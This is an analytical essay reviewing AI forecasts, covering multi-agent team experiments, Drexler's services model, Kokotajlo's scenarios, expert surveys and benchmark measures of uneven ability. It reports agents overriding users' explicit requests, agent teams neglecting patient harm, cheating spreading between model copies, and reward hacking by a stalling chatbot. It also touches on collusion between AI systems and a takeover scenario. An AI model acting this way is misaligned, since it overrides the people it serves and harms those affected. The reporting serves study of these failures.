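Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating no more than 14, which would miss at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal mattered more.

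With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, software from a single agent caught 59 percentage points more of the cases than software from a team. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the safety of the single model, or even from the same team's results on another task.

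Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they found out less often that it missed sick patients. Those who did find out were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

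A group chat and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety lead, who could change anyone's code, with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. This is a problem for Drexler's view, because the programmers had mostly kept to their own tasks, as he wanted services to do. When every agent does that, none is responsible for harm that comes from combining the parts, so the remedy makes one agent responsible for the whole.

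The experiment is limited evidence on Drexler's larger concern, because a team that misses sick patients to save money has made a bad choice but hasn't tried to take power from anyone. The experiment also treated the single agents' behaviour as the standard for good behaviour, and it tested models from only one company.

### When each agent has a different user

Millions of personal agents will also deal with other people's agents, often when both owners want the same thing. Paliskara and colleagues tested such situations in 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that acted for everyone with a team in which each agent acted for one person and could message the others.

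| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents obtained. The clinic row shows how often they both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient they displaced.

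Larger teams often did worse because many members did nothing. With a shared computing budget, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the fourth setting, the closest to Dots and Muse, personal assistants placed group food orders and arranged trips. In each scenario one person made an explicit request, and in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode it. Agents also paid before reading their messages. When the software prevented this, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without this change.

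The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because it sees everyone's requests at once. Teams can also improve a lot with better rules. Clear instructions on urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 team's success at the clinic to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, though the single agent didn't get the same instructions. The teams' weakness therefore seems to come largely from how people set them up, and human organisations need procedures for the same reasons. But nobody can give such instructions to agents that belong to strangers.

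These failures count against Kokotajlo's expectation that copies of one model would behave as a unit, since identical agents ignored and overrode one another. But these agents had different users, and copies with a common aim can cooperate far better, as METR saw at OpenAI.

### Copies that make the same choice

Identical agents can also hinder one another by thinking alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose whether to send a job to service A or service B. The group completed the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B, but only six jobs if all nine chose A. If each agent chose at random, with the best possible probability of choosing A, the group would average 7.4 jobs.

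Groups wasted capacity when all their members saw the same record of past successes. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste because it gave the agents a reason to choose differently from one another. In two models, agents chose A about as often overall whether the members of a group had the same number or different ones, but the groups with different numbers completed many more jobs.

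*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared human and AI drivers who received the same traffic warning. More than half of the 240 people averaged journeys of less than an hour, but none of the agents did. Each agent probably predicted which road the other drivers would choose after the warning and avoided it, but all the other agents did the same. People may have done better because they are more varied, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

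### General intelligence from a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI and credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea. Agents with different skills would pass each task to whichever agent did it best, perhaps through a market. The strongest model would cost too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists would remain in use.

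They suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. It might appear gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to distribute the work. Either way, tests of individual models could miss it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the idea and proposes that systems for governing economies of agents should monitor the whole network for general ability.

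The argument depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose two models each fail at 20% of tasks, and a router always picks a model that can do the task if there is one. The pair fails at 4% of tasks if the models' failures are independent, but at 20% if both models fail at the same tasks. Copies of one model can search more places at once, but they add no new skills except those that come from different tools or instructions.

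Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, for which one agent finds the documents, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the summary. A single agent with web search and a programming tool can now attempt every step. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which one agent often matched a team of copies, and coordination lowered accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the last. The Navier–Stokes proof may be a case of a network doing more than its members could alone, if no single agent could have found it in a reasonable time.

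Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that using copies of one model would reduce conflicting aims within a group. That may be true, but the sepsis teams were copies of one model with a shared task and still produced more dangerous software than one copy working alone.

### Structure, specialisation and safety

The structure of Drexler's forecast has held up best. At OpenAI, people give agents separate research tasks and no program rewrites itself, which is much closer to what he described than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. He was also right that developers could separate a system's learning from its use.

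Drexler was wrong to expect specialised models, but the jobs given to models are still specialised. The eight programmers in a sepsis team, for example, were the same model and differed only in what the manager had asked them to do. Suppose that in 2019 a believer in AI services gave a 15% chance that a few general models would supply most of the services, and a believer in one general agent gave 60%. That outcome favours the second view by four to one. If the same two people gave 85% and 25% to AI speeding up research without rewriting itself, that outcome favours Drexler's view by 3.4 to one. Neither side stated such figures, but with similar ones the two results nearly cancel out, so a single grade for the whole forecast would hide both.

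Drexler's safety argument relied on the systems being different. He thought people could easily prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems had different abilities and roles, competed to find one another's mistakes, and kept no memory of earlier dealings. Many teams in 2026 consist of copies of one model that share a record of their work, and Vaid's experiments showed how easily cheating spreads that way. Developers could still build teams the way Drexler recommended, with different models and separate records, but copying one good model is cheaper.

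## Forecasts extrapolated from early language models

Drexler and the forecasters before him had no general AI to look at. GPT-3, released in 2020, did few things reliably, but it would attempt almost any task people could describe in words. Later forecasters could therefore start from a working model and ask what its developers would do next, without first deciding what intelligence is.

### The scaling argument of 2020

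GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it was far more capable. Researchers had also noticed that a language model's average error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power, C, on training. The relation is roughly

L = aC^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers can estimate from small, cheap models. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase reduces it by 11% again. As long as the trend continued, a company could buy a better model without having any new ideas.

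However, the curve only gives the error in predicting text, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before a model could write working programs or solve equations. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the human brain. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power the brain has, how much more it would take to train a comparable AI, and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. This method produces a date but gives very little information about what the AI will be like. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, she arrived at 2052 for AI that can do everything people can. Two years later she moved the date to 2040, partly because the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

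Google's model PaLM, released in April 2022, introduced no important new idea. Google trained it with more computing power than GPT-3, and it improved about as much as the curve implied. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated date for a fairly general AI had dropped from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then moved about 15 years later, and it fell sharply again after PaLM. Alexander was unimpressed by these swings, since PaLM had mostly confirmed what people already suspected.

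### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to describe the AI itself in *What 2026 looks like*, a fictional history he published in August 2021. He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, supposing that each year had happened as he described before he wrote the next. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

He explained his reasoning to Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Developers with a model that predicts text would obviously train it to produce text that people want, he said, which would give them a chatbot. Next they would have it write out intermediate steps, or "notes to self", and search the web before answering. Then they would connect several such processes, so that one could call on another and a third could review the work. He called these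 arrangements bureaucracies. One of his examples was an assistant that buys a USB stick. A large bureaucracy receives the request and passes it to a smaller one that specialises in shopping, which compares prices and reviews and makes the purchase.

| Set in | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies adapt large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT appeared that November |
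| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but often get distracted | Right about the method, though it began to work well late that year |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| 2025 | Running models for longer, in bureaucracies, matters more than making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | Models become agents by training on games such as Diplomacy | They trained on mathematics, programming and web research |
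| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work, and hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right, but more than a billion people do |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda helps split the internet into rival territories | Mostly wrong |

The AI bureaucracies in Kokotajlo's forecast divide up work as Drexler's services do, but they consist largely of calls to the same general models. This is close to how companies build teams of agents in 2026. Kokotajlo was also fairly accurate about how models would misbehave. In his forecast for 2024, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations and finds it stalling to make them longer, a simple case of reward hacking. In his forecast for 2025, researchers tempt models to betray people, get confusing results, and argue about what they mean. He and Collier agree that this happened.

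Kokotajlo correctly expected developers to combine language models with the reinforcement learning that had produced game-playing programs, but he took this too literally and assumed that the models would practise on games. He told Collier that he should have thought more about the business side. A model needs a great deal of computation to follow a video game, and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra revenue. A program called Cicero mastered Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2022, three years earlier than in his story, but it had little to do with how companies later built agents.

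The other two big misses depended on institutions more than on AI. Kokotajlo thought chip factories would open sooner than they did. He also expected campaigns, governments and technology companies to train models to shift people's opinions, until the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia each had a separate part of the internet. He now considers this forecast basically wrong, and one reason he gives is that technology companies became less willing to take sides openly. He points out, though, that successful manipulation would be hard to detect.

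He also gives himself slightly too much credit. When Collier suggested that he had overestimated how quickly the physical world would change, he replied that he had predicted no self-driving cars. In his scenario for 2023, self-driving cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so he was too pessimistic about them.

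In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, including American limits on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than in 2024 as forecast. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was introducing a scenario the two had written together. Still, anyone can compare Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with events, and few others that year described chatbots, written reasoning and assistants in roughly the right order. Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the exact years right.

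### What machine learning researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 answered. Each estimated when AI would reach a random selection from 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Some gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years.

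The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of first beating them at every task. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than wrong.

Katja Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. About 740 researchers answered, most of them new. Alexander compared both sets of median answers with what AI had done by 2023, using three judges to settle doubtful cases.

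| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker at world-champion level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
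| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 respondents predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached, including the poker milestone. Alexander wondered whether these had seemed like trick questions, so he also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

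The worst error in the 2016 forecasts was about mathematics. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast was that AI would write a bestseller by 2049, work as a surgeon by 2053, and do research mathematics by about 2060. The mathematical milestone is demanding, since the AI must choose the theorems itself and prove them routinely. Even so, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and hardly anyone in the survey can have expected AI to progress so much faster in mathematics than in household chores. The 2022 respondents improved on the earlier forecasts by giving much earlier dates for both mathematical milestones, although they did badly on other questions.

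### Two readings of the same surveys

Alexander counted the errors in the 2016 survey and found that six milestones came earlier than expected and six came later, which suggests no bias towards optimism or pessimism. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Cotra sorted the same errors by kind of task. Language and programming came sooner than the researchers expected, while games and robotics came later. These opposite errors cancel out in Alexander's total, so readers need Cotra's breakdown to see what form AI took.

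They agree that the 2022 survey went badly, but Alexander's explanation makes even the 2016 result look accidental. He suspects that people who haven't thought hard about a question choose a time that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something difficult but possible. A researcher who gave that answer in 2016 looked brilliant when the milestone was reached in 2022 or 2023, but one who gave it in 2022 looked foolish. The median date moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved by six years if respondents always named the same interval, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind.

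Cotra's reading is more favorable to the researchers, since it implies that they mainly had a blind spot about language, and it has some support. The most striking success Alexander found, the school essay in exactly 2023, depends on his use of the median date. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from both kinds of question and got 2026, so by their method the essay came early, like the programming and the factual questions. The researchers' date for AI that beats people at every task also moved closer, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the larger one that Grace ran in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). If they had still expected it to take the same number of years, the date would have been 2068.

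Professional forecasters also underestimated progress. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict the best scores a year later on MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, and MATH, a test with problems from school mathematics competitions. According to Cotra, the forecasters expected MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. They expected MATH to rise from 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than they did. He then adjusted, and his predictions for 2023 were good.

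Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version soon after the survey closed. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. AI solved two within about a year. The first solution was a surprise of 0.3 bits for the first group and 1.7 bits for the second. These figures understate the error because the forecasts covered the whole period to 2040 and don't show whether anyone expected a solution so soon.

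By spring 2026, the institute's experts and its best forecasters both had higher expectations of AI's impact than nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

In a survey of predictions for 2025, participants were about right on test scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI (AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

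### How *AI 2027* has done

Kokotajlo used his method again in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Alexander and three others. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company whose AI takes over programming early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

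The story *AI 2027* contains enough numbers for people to grade it as events unfold. If a measure was supposed to reach some level in six months and took nine, progress on it ran at 67% of the forecast pace. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65% when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the forecast 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion.

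Most of the story's descriptive claims came true on schedule. Programming agents took instructions and made large changes on their own, while assistants for ordinary errands struggled to find users in 2025. The story was less accurate about the number of leading companies. Its fictional company leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap was at most two months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They judged the section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, very accurate. They counted the mid-2026 prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects as a miss.

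Three months later, part of the forecast looked too cautious. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive of the three versions of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. But METR's other methods gave a wide range of results, and at the low end AI's contribution would be too small to put events ahead of the story.

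They moved their dates for the main milestones later during 2025, and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

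### Whether extrapolation beats theory

With enough forecasters, somebody will be right by luck, so accurate forecasts by people who extrapolated from real models don't prove that they understood AI better than people who theorised about intelligence. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, mostly for the following year, and 48% were fully correct. If each of Kokotajlo's four main steps (chatbots, written reasoning, bureaucracies and assistants) had the same 48% chance of being right, independently of the others, one writer would get all four right about 5% of the time. Among 20 such writers, the chance that at least one did would be about 66%.

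Hardly anyone else wrote a story that detailed in 2021, which was one of Kokotajlo's complaints, so 20 is probably too many. The steps also weren't independent, since each made the next more likely. *AI 2027* is better evidence of his skill, because people could follow it from the start instead of picking it out afterwards. Its record is good but less striking. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a similar forecast from 2024, *Situational Awareness*. It lists three major predictions as on track, four that can't be graded yet, and one that was clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade away.

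Extrapolation also gives different forecasts depending on which trend is extended. The researchers who made the MATH test extrapolated from scores that rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as more scale. The best score then rose from 7% to 50% in a year and a half, with most of the gain coming from one model, Google's Minerva. The experts in the 2022 survey could look at the same models as Kokotajlo and still got the next few months wrong. He differed from them partly in working out what each step would make possible, whereas they answered separate questions.

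His essay also contains a good deal of theory. In describing a chatbot that stalls for time, he applies an old worry about badly chosen rewards to a new product. Forecasts based on theory alone were less accurate. Hofstadter, for example, started from ideas about what minds are, and said in 2023 that he had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years.

The comparison is also unfair to the older forecasters. By 2021, forecasters could see from GPT-3 that ability could come from human writing and that one model could cover almost any subject, which settled two of the seven questions about form. Good and Bostrom had to guess at both, and they were looking much further ahead. A trend with a 90% chance of continuing each year has a 59% chance of lasting five years but only a 1.5% chance of lasting forty. Forecasters therefore can't rely on trends alone to describe AI forty years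 from now, however well trends worked from 2021 to 2026.

Even Kokotajlo's forecasts for the next few years depend on more than trends. He never published his draft for 2027, in which AI takes over the world, and he later complained that many readers had found the story up to 2026 plausible without noticing where it led. He told Collier that *AI 2027* required more technological changes than the first essay, including AI that learns continually, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. He had much less to extrapolate from for these changes than for his 2021 predictions, since he could already see in GPT-3 an early version of each thing he predicted then.

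## Whether intelligence lies on a single scale

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all wrote as if a system could have more or less intelligence, much as it can have more or less memory. If so, "human level" is a point on a line, and a forecaster can ask when AI will reach that point and how soon it will move past it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the idea of an exponential intelligence explosion depends on this assumption, because a curve needs one quantity on its vertical axis.

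### The village idiot and Einstein

In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the village idiot to Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky called this view parochial. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two close together. The rest of the line was for minds that nobody had built yet. He argued that the village idiot is much closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee in brain design, because the two humans have the same brain structures and perhaps a few minor genetic differences. Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

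In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared AI progress to a train that probably won't stop at "Humanville Station" but will "swoosh right by". According to Brundage, Bostrom also followed Yudkowsky in thinking that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein in intelligence than Einstein is to a superintelligence. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a similar scenario, in which AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 but far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

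AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that AI won't necessarily cross the range of human intelligence quickly just because human brains are similar. A stopped watch may differ from a working one by a single bent tooth, but someone who has learned to build watches that don't run could still need years to build one that works.

People have drawn two separate conclusions from Yudkowsky's line. One is that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, and nothing language models have done counts against this. The other is that AI will cross the human range very fast. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he added that the time was still a small part of AI's 75-year history.

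The time models take to go from below human level to above it also varies by ability. In 2021 the best model solved 7% of a set of school math competition problems, and five years later AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Over the same period models became much better at making charts, but none can yet make them to the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

The idea of a single scale also lay behind an older belief, that a machine would need general intelligence to understand language fully. AI researchers called problems that required general intelligence "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would amount to solving them all. The belief was reasonable, because understanding a sentence often requires knowledge of the world. To tell what "it" refers to in "she dropped the glass on the table and it broke", a reader has to know that glasses break more easily than tables. Other sentences depend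 on facts about money, jealousy or the weather, so a program that could handle every sentence would have to reason about everything people discuss.

In 2023, GPT-4 understood most ordinary requests but was nowhere near able to do original science. The older belief no longer predicts anything if its defenders count every remaining weakness as incomplete understanding, for example by replying that a model which misjudges a bookcase doesn't fully understand the word "full".

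### The case for one scale

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch's capabilities index, which METR used in a modified form to measure progress at Anthropic, therefore gives each model a single ability:

chance of success = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of an item, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance of success. In Epoch's index, an item is a whole benchmark, and the chance of success is the model's score on it. Epoch estimates all the values together from many models' results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

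The table illustrates how much one number can explain. It gives the calculated chance of success for a model with ability 2 and for its successor with ability 4.

| Item | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = 0, a = 1) | 88% | 98% |
| Hard (b = 3, a = 1) | 27% | 73% |
| Hard, with a sharp threshold (b = 3, a = 3) | 5% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the new model had barely improved at one skill and gained another from nothing. Uneven gains and sudden jumps, such as those on ARC-AGI-3, are therefore compatible with a single ability that rises steadily.

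The formula does rule out reversals. A model with more ability than another should have a better chance of getting each item right, apart from random error. Epoch's own results contain some exceptions. For example, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. Reversals between models of different generations are much rarer, and it would be hard to find a test of reasoning on which GPT-4 beats GPT-6 Astra.

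Some of the evidence for a common factor comes from researchers who were looking for separate abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than GPT-5, on 15 mental functions in four groups: metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. A model's overall score is the average of its four group scores. Across the models, the standard deviation was between 6.8 and 9.6 points for each group and 6.5 for the overall score. If the group scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of the overall score would be about 4. A figure of 6.5 implies a typical correlation between groups of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which means that models that were good at one kind of awareness were usually good at the others.

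### Equal averages and different profiles

In a hypothetical example, a person scores 60, 62 and 58 on three tests, and a model scores 98, 65 and 17. Both average 60, but the person's scores span 4 points and the model's span 81. Which of them scores higher overall depends on how the tester combines the scores.

| Method | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60 | 60 |
| Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 60 | 72 |
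| Weights of 20%, 30% and 50% | 60 | 48 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 48 |
| Lowest score | 58 | 17 |

The choice of formula for measuring intelligence makes almost no difference for a person, so people seldom think about it when comparing one another. For a language model, though, it determines whether the system is above or below human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no formula is the right one, because any formula that gives a system an intelligence of, say, 3.56 will have an equally plausible alternative that gives a very different figure.

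In 2014, Hanson made a related objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Brundage quotes him as saying that intelligence is "just the name we give to being better at many mental tasks". Hanson argued that if many separate mental tools produce intelligence, there is no one place to improve it.

Another reason people's abilities look even is that people wrote the tests. Yudkowsky noted that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, which a cheap calculator does instantly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people have tiny working memories and soon forget what they learn. A tester who started from tasks that are easy for computers would find human abilities extremely uneven. The human standard is still the practical one for employers, because they have built most jobs around what people can do.

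### Two attempts to measure the unevenness

In AwarenessBench, human scores on a typical function spanned 9.44 points and model scores spanned 45.27. For each function, Li and colleagues took the gap between the best and worst of three human group averages (for 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students) and the gap between the best and worst of 18 individual models. These gaps measure how much the groups or models differed on the same function, so they can't be used to conclude that one person's abilities are more even than one model's.

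The figures don't show that people are more alike than models. Group averages vary less than individuals do, and 18 scores usually span a wider range than three. If individual people varied as much as individual models, the three groups were equally able, and scores followed a bell curve, the models' range would be about seven times as wide as the range of the group averages. It is actually 4.8 times as wide.

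Other results from the same study are better evidence of an uneven profile. The best model's overall score was 66.8, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7. But on 9 of the 13 functions that people were tested on, the highest model score beat all three human groups, while the weakest human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness. The self-awareness figure is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues gave every human participant a perfect score for recognising their own writing.

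As models' overall scores rose, they tended to get worse at two tasks: listing which facts in a problem they had used to solve it, and answering consistently when asked a personal question, such as their favourite ice-cream flavour, ten times. A single ability that improves performance on every task can't explain these declines, although it is debatable whether answering personal questions consistently makes a language model more capable.

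*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single ability in the formula with eight. The study used about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks, and two language models rated how much each question demanded of each ability, from 0 to 5. The researchers could then use a model's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand at which each ability failed. Their formula gives extra weight to the ability that falls furthest short, because knowing a lot of facts doesn't make up for planning badly.

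The six Google and OpenAI models tested in the study had very similar strengths and weaknesses. Semantic memory, or factual knowledge, averaged 5.6 on the study's scale, while object permanence, or keeping track of things that are out of sight, averaged 0.3. The models' averages across all eight abilities ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7, so scores varied much more between abilities than between models.

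However, a high demand on memory isn't necessarily as hard to meet as an equally rated demand on social understanding, so some of the gap between 5.6 and 0.3 may come from the rating scales. Prunty and colleagues also didn't test people, who might show some of the same gaps. Comparing models on the same ability is safer because the scale is the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, pulled ahead mainly in planning, where the others were weak. It scored 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next-best model, while scores for knowledge and language varied relatively little between models.

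### How a common factor can leave large gaps

A single number can rank models very well even if it can't compare them with people. Here are invented scores for three generations of a model and for one person:

| | Programming | Judging everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 50 | 10 |
| Second generation | 70 | 30 |
| Third generation | 90 | 50 |
| Person | 60 | 90 |

The models' scores on programming and everyday scenes always differ by 40 points, so they are perfectly correlated and either one predicts the other. But the person can't be given a single place in the sequence of models, because they score between the first and second generations on programming and far above the third on everyday scenes.

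Epoch's index compares models with other models. If all of them struggle with a test, the formula gives it a high difficulty, even if any child could pass it. The index can therefore fit the models well without showing that people and models share a scale. The similar profiles that Prunty and colleagues found would produce such a fit.

Scores can also rise together for reasons other than a shared ability. Between the ages of four and twelve, children's heights and vocabularies are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which would raise most scores even if the underlying skills were separate.

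Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows mathematically how a model's performance can stay uneven as it improves overall. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. At a pylon the model has the correct answer, and between pylons it estimates from the nearest ones, with the largest errors midway. In his example, spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Users therefore encounter a model's weak areas more often than the plain average suggests.

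Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. In Gans's formula, the expected squared error in the middle of a span is a quarter of the span's length, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on the short spans and from 2 to 1 on the long ones. The absolute difference halves, but the error on the long spans is still four times the error on the short ones.

Gans assumes that knowledge is scattered at random and that scaling up simply adds more of it. A developer who knew where the widest gaps were could add knowledge there and reduce their relative size as well.

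METR's data on software tasks show a similar pattern. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026), the length of task that the best models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Throughout that period, the length they complete 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the 50% length. People's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. On tasks ten times as long as their respective 50% lengths, the paper's fitted curves give models a 4% success rate and people 20%. The difference depends partly on the type of curve, since the one METR uses would give models about 12%.

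### Where the gaps come from

Mineault and colleagues blame the training data. People write down their conclusions far more often than the mental steps that led to them, and they leave hardly any written trace of some abilities, such as monitoring their own work, abandoning a bad strategy, and sensing how somebody feels. Mineault and colleagues call these abilities "cognitive dark matter", because we can infer that people have them but seldom see them directly in the data.

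To illustrate the idea, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to make a web page where users could practise three chess positions, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of competent code, but none did the task reliably. They most often failed by including impossible positions. In a longer session, the programming agent Claude Code kept making this mistake after feedback, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. A novice programmer might have had more trouble with the code, but would probably have noticed that the puzzles didn't work.

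Developers may overlook such weaknesses because they rarely test for them. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had used to present three models in late 2025. Only an earlier version of ARC-AGI and a simulation of customer service clearly tested abilities on the researchers' list.

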